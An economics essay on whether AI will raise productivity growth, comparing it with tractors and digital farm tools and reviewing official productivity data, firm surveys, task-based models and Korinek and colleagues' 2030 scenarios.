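The gains for each farm are small. In 2016, USDA economist David Schimmelpfennig estimated that mapping raised operating profit on corn farms by almost 3 percent, guidance by 2.5 percent and variable-rate equipment by 1.1 percent, after adjusting for other differences between farms that used these tools and farms that did not. Mapping and guidance had smaller effects on profit after overhead costs such as machinery.

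These profit gains translate into even smaller TFP gains. Suppose a farm sells $100 of corn and has an operating profit of $40. If all three gains added up, profit would rise by about 6.6 percent, or $2.60, which is 2.6 percent of sales. If half of all farm production achieved this over twenty years, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to national farm TFP growth. This estimate is high because it ignores overhead and applies the corn results to livestock.

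Farm TFP grew by only 0.45 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, while digital tools spread. It might have grown slightly less without them, but they did not sustain the growth rates of the tractor era, when TFP grew by more than 2 percent a year in the Minnesota series. One reason may be that the tractor and the combine let one person do the work of several, while automatic steering usually left the driver in the cab and did more to save seed and fuel and reduce fatigue than to save labor.

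Farmers bought software, but its measured effect was smaller than that of machines designed for a few crops. This result counts against the claim that a general-purpose technology brings large gains wherever people adopt it. It does not show how much software has done in banking or logistics, where more of the work consists of handling information.

### AI and the official figures

US productivity has grown faster since AI, the newest part of the computer record, became widespread. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, or about 0.9 percent within the quarter, according to the official release of November 5 as reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours hardly increased. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.1 percent (Bureau of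 Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

Growth rates for single quarters are volatile and get revised, so a longer average is more useful. The November release also raised growth in the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. In 2025, growth in business output per hour swung from −1.0 percent in the first quarter to 5.2 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Since late 2019, output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. That is clearly faster than in the 2010s, but only about equal to the average since 1947.

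Syverson starts the count in mid-2022, after the pandemic had stopped distorting the data, and also finds growth of 2.2 percent a year. This has so far raised output per hour about 3 percent above where the trend of the 2010s would have put it. AI investment was still small in 2022, which suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. A rise in business formation and job changes during the recovery from the pandemic fits the timing better. AI could be contributing now, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer growth stays at the faster rate.

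Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude more firmly in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists also think AI appears to meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, and they expect it to have large and lasting effects. A technology can evidently qualify as general-purpose years before it has much measurable effect on growth.

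### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

If AI were already raising productivity, growth should have sped up more in sectors that use more of it. Syverson compared each sector's AI adoption with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25. The measure of adoption was the share of firms, weighted by employment, that told the Census Bureau they had adopted AI. The change tended to be larger in sectors with more AI, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing is the main exception, since its contribution rose sharply even though it uses little AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient case when there are so few sectors.

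In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed used more detailed industry data. Each additional percentage point in the share of an industry's firms using AI was associated with 0.2 percentage points more annual productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. Differences in AI adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth across industries.

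That relationship is too strong to be believable as cause and effect. If it were causal, an industry where a tenth of firms use AI would grow by 2.8 percent a year with AI and only 0.8 percent without it. It seems more likely that industries such as software and data processing were already growing quickly and also adopted AI early. Çakır Melek and Miller note that causality could run in both directions. They also found that AI adoption explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how much industries had increased their contribution to national growth since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, although manufacturers report less use of AI.

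Their data also allow a version of Harberger's test. They ranked industries from the lowest contribution to growth to the highest, then added up the contributions in that order. From late 2022 to mid-2025, the running total did not rise above zero until it included industries making up about 64 percent of the economy. The remaining industries produced all of the net growth of about 2.5 percent a year. Growth in the 2010s was less than half as fast but more evenly spread. Recent growth therefore looks more like Harberger's "mushrooms" (concentrated in some industries) than his "yeast" (spread evenly), although early adopters of a general-purpose technology could produce the same pattern before others catch up.

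### Adjusting for how hard firms work

Output per hour can also rise because businesses get busier. A restaurant that serves more customers with the same staff has higher productivity without any new technology. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, therefore prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect. In the fourth quarter of 2025, productivity growth was 1.8 percent on the headline measure but only 0.2 percent on the adjusted one.

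The first number is an annualized rate for one quarter, and the second is growth over a year. The gap is wider when both cover the same year. Business output per hour rose by 2.5 percent over that year in the official data as of August 2026, so the adjustment would have to remove more than two percentage points.

That is a large gap to attribute to people and machines working harder. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they infer it from signs such as changes in weekly hours. Frey describes the 0.2 percent as labor productivity growth, but it may be TFP growth, since the source is the bank's page on TFP. If so, extra capital per worker accounts for some of the gap. In the official accounts for 2025, capital contributed 0.9 points. Frey's figure is a good reason not to credit AI with the whole pickup, but it is weak evidence that underlying productivity has stalled.

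### What firms and workers report

Surveys can detect a gain that is still too small or too recent for national statistics. *Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest international survey of executives on AI and productivity, covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

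TBPN Digest (2026), a technology news summary, objects that executives may not recognize what their staff gain from AI, and that a question about hours of use misses agents that work overnight. Both concerns are reasonable, but a manager's report of no change in sales, costs or staffing is still relevant, because time saved raises measured productivity only if the firm turns it into more output or fewer paid hours.

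Workers report more, and the St. Louis Fed used their estimates of time saved to calculate that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024. That would be more than a quarter of all productivity growth over the period, which was 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024. Fortune calls the gain modest next to these annual rates, but the 1.1 percent covers both years. The estimate seems high for a technology that most firms were barely using, and it assumes that workers judged their savings correctly and spent the time on other work.

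Experiments on particular tasks often find gains too. Imas reviews a growing number of these studies in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and points out that participants often receive training and instructions to use the tool. Ordinary employees may not know how to use it well, or may not use it at all.

Frey adds that somebody has to check the AI's output, a burden he calls a "verification tax". Suppose a report takes an hour to write without AI, and AI can draft it in five minutes. The writer saves 25 minutes if checking takes thirty, but loses five if the errors are hard to spot and checking takes an hour. This could explain why an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent in customer support, where answers are easy to judge, while experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI tools.

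The programming result comes from early-2025 tools, and Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that newer models can complete much longer programming tasks. Better models may need less checking, and some checking can be automated. Where a person remains legally responsible for the result, as in medicine or law, checking is likely to remain a weak link for longer.

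## Projections of what AI will add to growth

A projection is weak evidence about growth because it depends on assumptions that nobody can yet confirm. But researchers can use the farm and computer records to check many of the assumptions behind AI projections, such as how fast a technology spreads, how much it saves on each task and where people spend the savings.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

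In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) consider what kind of invention generative AI is, using three earlier inventions as examples. The light bulb represents inventions that raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, the dynamo represents general-purpose technologies, and the microscope represents inventions that make research more efficient.

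Like the light bulb, generative AI has at least made workers more productive at some tasks. Baily and colleagues cite field studies in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 percent faster, and writers produced better text faster. But they also cite a McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of the companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall earnings.

The paper concludes that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. As evidence for the dynamo, it cites fast-growing use, heavy investment in data centers, new applications in finance, health care and electricity generation, and models that matched human performance on one test after another. For the microscope, it examines whether AI helps researchers observe, analyze, communicate and organize their work, and looks for signs of this in patents and companies' earnings calls.

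That is a reasonable reading of the technology, but it doesn't establish how much growth to expect. Baily and colleagues think a method of invention raises growth permanently. In Jones's model, a single improvement in research tools produces only another level effect, though a slow one, and AI would have to keep making research more efficient to raise growth permanently. Baily and colleagues also note that demand for light bulbs led to central power stations, so even their example of a one-off invention prompted others.

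### How much could perfect software add?

Jones and Tonetti give a simple reason to expect less from AI than its abilities suggest. Software is about 2 percent of GDP. If software became infinitely productive and the amount of everything else stayed the same, output would rise by

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $s$ is software's share of GDP and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When $\sigma$ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the answer is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Merely doubling software's productivity would already deliver half of that.

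The same formula also applies to larger parts of the economy. Conversable Economist reports an illustration by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent over a few decades. The formula gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.2. The table shows how much the GDP gain depends on the elasticity and on whether the people and machines that AI replaces do other work.

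| Gain in output if part of the economy becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent), nobody changes tasks | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Software, replaced workers and machines do other tasks | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| All cognitive labor (50 percent), nobody changes tasks | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| All cognitive labor, replaced inputs do other tasks | 138% | 169% | 300% |

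The bottom row is too optimistic because it assumes that a replaced accountant is immediately as productive as an experienced nurse or electrician. But the row above it is too pessimistic over several decades. Most of Steckel and White's estimate of the tractor's value came from the work that former farm workers did elsewhere, and an estimate for AI that leaves out the work replaced workers do in other jobs could miss most of the gain.

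To project growth over time, Jones and Tonetti extend their task model so that machines also take over research. More automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If automation follows its past pattern in American private business, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes. Income in the model then becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy, so the date only marks when the model's growth passes every limit. The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

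Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, so it is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to differ from earlier machines. The second simulation partly answers this objection because it includes a break with the past, but the evidence for such a break has to come from outside the model. For most of the economy to improve like computers, machines would have to take over construction, nursing and haircuts about as quickly as they took over work in the computer industry.

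### Three scenarios for 2030

Many forecasters use a simpler method, multiplying how much of the economy's work AI affects by how much it saves on that work. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu used the same formula in 2024 as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, but with different inputs. As a result, Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel expected 0.7.

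Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build three scenarios around this formula. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. To a first approximation, the gain in TFP is

$$\Delta \ln TFP \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here $s_L$ is labor's share of income (60 percent), $m$ is the share of human work that AI can affect, $d$ is the share of that work in which people use AI, and $a$ is the gain from each use, in logarithms. In the middle scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by the start of 2030.

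| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | As in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
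| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth, a year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises more than TFP because businesses build more equipment to do the newly automated work. In the substantial scenario, the extra capital accounts for more than half of the gain. As with the tractor, much of the higher output per worker would come from investment in machines.

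In the extreme scenario, AI replaces workers in 27 percent of their work by 2030 (90 percent of 30 percent), up from about 1 percent in mid-2026. To get there, it would have to take over about 8.6 percent of the remaining human work each year. The substantial scenario implies 2.4 percent a year and the modest one 0.4 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks a year in American farming and 3.2 percent in software. The substantial scenario would therefore require AI alone to match the pace of all past automation, and the extreme one would require it to go about four times as fast. This comparison is rough because the historical rates come from ChatGPT's estimates.

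In the extreme scenario, AI also spreads much faster than tractors did. AI's share of the work it could do rises from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, while tractors took about twenty years to go from 11 to 65 percent of farm pulling power. AI can spread faster because it runs on computers that offices already own, whereas tractors had to replace horses that could still work. Even so, automatic steering, which is also software, took fifteen years to spread from 5 percent of American corn land to more than half.

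Research adds very little to growth in any of the scenarios. In the extreme one, a richer economy spends about a third more on research by 2030, but the stock of ideas rises by only 0.6 percent, because each year's extra research adds a little and the full effect takes decades. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways in which AI research could speed up automation. In the model, though, the 15 percent growth comes from a fast rise to a higher level of output through 2030.

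The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so it is too early to tell from productivity figures which one is closest. Korinek expects the next year or two to be informative, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### What double-digit growth would take

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which is close to the 5.4 percent in the substantial scenario. The two papers differ more on how seriously to take the extreme case than on the middle case.

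Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it becomes ten times as large in fifteen years and a hundred times as large in thirty. To double in fifteen years, the economy's total output would have to grow about as fast as output per hour did on American farms between 1930 and 1960, when it roughly quadrupled.

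They accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, because machines that replace labor remove the limit imposed by a fixed number of workers. But they list five assumptions that must all hold for this to happen. The table compares these with the extreme scenario and the historical record.

| Moll and Imas's assumption | Extreme scenario | Farm and computer record |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automation across the economy | AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, none of it physical | Tractors and digital farm tools took decades to spread |
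| Continued high spending on what AI automates | Some spending shifts to work that people still do | Spending on food and on computers fell as a share of income |
| Enough buyers, and firms that invest | Capital grows quickly, and weak demand can't slow the economy | Farmers' lower costs led to lower prices more than to larger sales |
| No cyber incidents that destroy economic value | Left out | No comparable case |
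| Explosive technology growth from automated research | The stock of ideas rises by only 0.6 percent | Research productivity fell in farming and in chipmaking |

The farm record bears most directly on the second assumption. *The task is not the job* summarizes an essay by Imas, *What will be scarce?*, which holds that as AI makes cognitive work cheap, people will spend more on things they value partly because a person made or did them. It adds the supply-side argument that a job can survive even when AI does most of its separate tasks. Scarce physical inputs could have the same effect as scarce human work. The IMF (2026) warns that energy bottlenecks could delay AI's spread.

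The third assumption matters most in the extreme scenario, where total labor income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that a mass-market economy declines if automation takes away its customers' wages. In this scenario, owners of capital buy or invest instead. But the model assumes that they spend enough, so its result isn't evidence against Ford.

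Moll and Imas overstate their case when they say that all five assumptions must hold. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent even though research adds almost nothing and AI does less than a third of all work. A fast enough rise in the level of output can by itself produce a year or two of double-digit growth. To keep growing at that rate, the economy would need something like their full list, because AI would otherwise run out of cognitive work to take over.

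This distinction matters for a bet that Moll has made. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner win unless American real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. They put up 240,000 dollars against 60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. The bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20 percent, so MacAskill's side can take it without thinking explosive growth likely. The extreme scenario would be just enough for that side to win, even if growth fell back the year after.

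### Generative AI and the steam engine

The economist David Deming compares generative AI to steam power on farms in *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. Engines could not replace farm horses until the gasoline tractor was developed, and Deming expects that generative AI will also need complementary innovation before it transforms office work. In early studies, generative AI made workers 20 to 25 percent more productive in writing, programming, customer service and consulting. Farm labor productivity rose by about 300 percent between 1930 and 1960, and Deming asks whether ChatGPT could produce an equal gain by making a competent professional in any job four times as productive.

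Comparing the sizes of the two gains is unfair to AI. The 300 percent gain took thirty years and includes the effects of better seed, fertilizer and larger farms, while the 20 to 25 percent gain was measured soon after people received an early tool. Deming is right, however, to scale down a gain on some tasks to reflect the whole job. A 25 percent gain on a fifth of someone's work raises their total output by only about 4 or 5 percent.

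AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have since done far more than the tools in those studies. In early 2026, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* described a programmer who had produced 10,000 lines of usable code in a day. It also reported a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI had written essentially all of the company's product Claude Cowork. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that the predicted explosion in AI's abilities has begun.

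Some tasks may therefore have passed Deming's test already. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate, based on conversations with Claude, of an average gain of 1.6 in logarithms, or about fivefold. They start from about a quarter of that estimate, in line with field trials and the experience of leading firms. That caution seems right because people bring AI the tasks it does well. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, since someone still has to decide what the program should do and whether customers want it.

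The speed of AI's improvement is a better reason to doubt the analogy with steam. Farms needed a different engine to replace steam, whereas generative AI went from chat assistants to agents within a few years by improving the same core technology. The comparison is more useful when it comes to horses. Just as a farmer with a steam thresher still had to feed a team of horses, a company that uses AI for most of a job saves less than it expects if it still has to employ someone to do the rest.

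### Could AI break the farm pattern?

Farm machines raised productivity enormously in agriculture, which then became too small a share of the economy to affect national growth much. AI might escape this limit because it can work in every sector, including those that grow as others shrink, and because, unlike farm machines, it can do research that leads to better technology.

Jones's equation shows what automated research could change. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI twice as good does twice as much of it on the same computers. Research effort $S$ then rises in proportion to $A$, the level of the technology, and the equation becomes

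$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is now a different constant. If $\beta$ is below 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is above 1, progress slows. Bloom and colleagues' estimates are 0.2 for computer chips, 2.2 for farm TFP and 3.1 for the whole economy. So a loop of this kind could plausibly run away in a field like computing, but would die out in one like farming unless something else added to research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that it could run away in AI software. They also consider two possible brakes: researchers may need ever more computing power to find better methods, and each new model takes time to train.

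Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to do most human work could speed up growth about tenfold. Today, doubling the number of machines less than doubles output, because the number of workers stays the same. If businesses could build AI workers too, doubling both would double output, and new ideas would increase it further. The larger output would pay for still more machines and AI workers. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.

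The best reason to expect the farm pattern to continue is that essential physical work remains. About 38 percent of American workers are in occupations outside the group that Korinek and colleagues class as cognitive. In the extreme scenario, these workers' wages end up 34 percent higher than they would without AI, because their work becomes the scarce part of production. Aghion and colleagues argue that research is also held back by essential steps that are hard to improve. An AI might design a thousand new wheat varieties in an afternoon, but breeders would still have to grow them for several seasons to learn which ones resist rust and drought.

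Whether AI breaks the pattern therefore depends a good deal on robots. Deming notes that tractors removed the need for muscle in growing grain, while picking fruit stayed labor-intensive because it takes careful hands and quick judgment. Machines with computer vision are starting to pick blueberries and strawberries. If robots improve as quickly as AI has at writing code, the remaining weak links could disappear much sooner than the farm record suggests. But if progress is as slow as the tractor's, which took about twenty years of redesign to suit most crops, AI could transform office work and still leave national growth in single digits.
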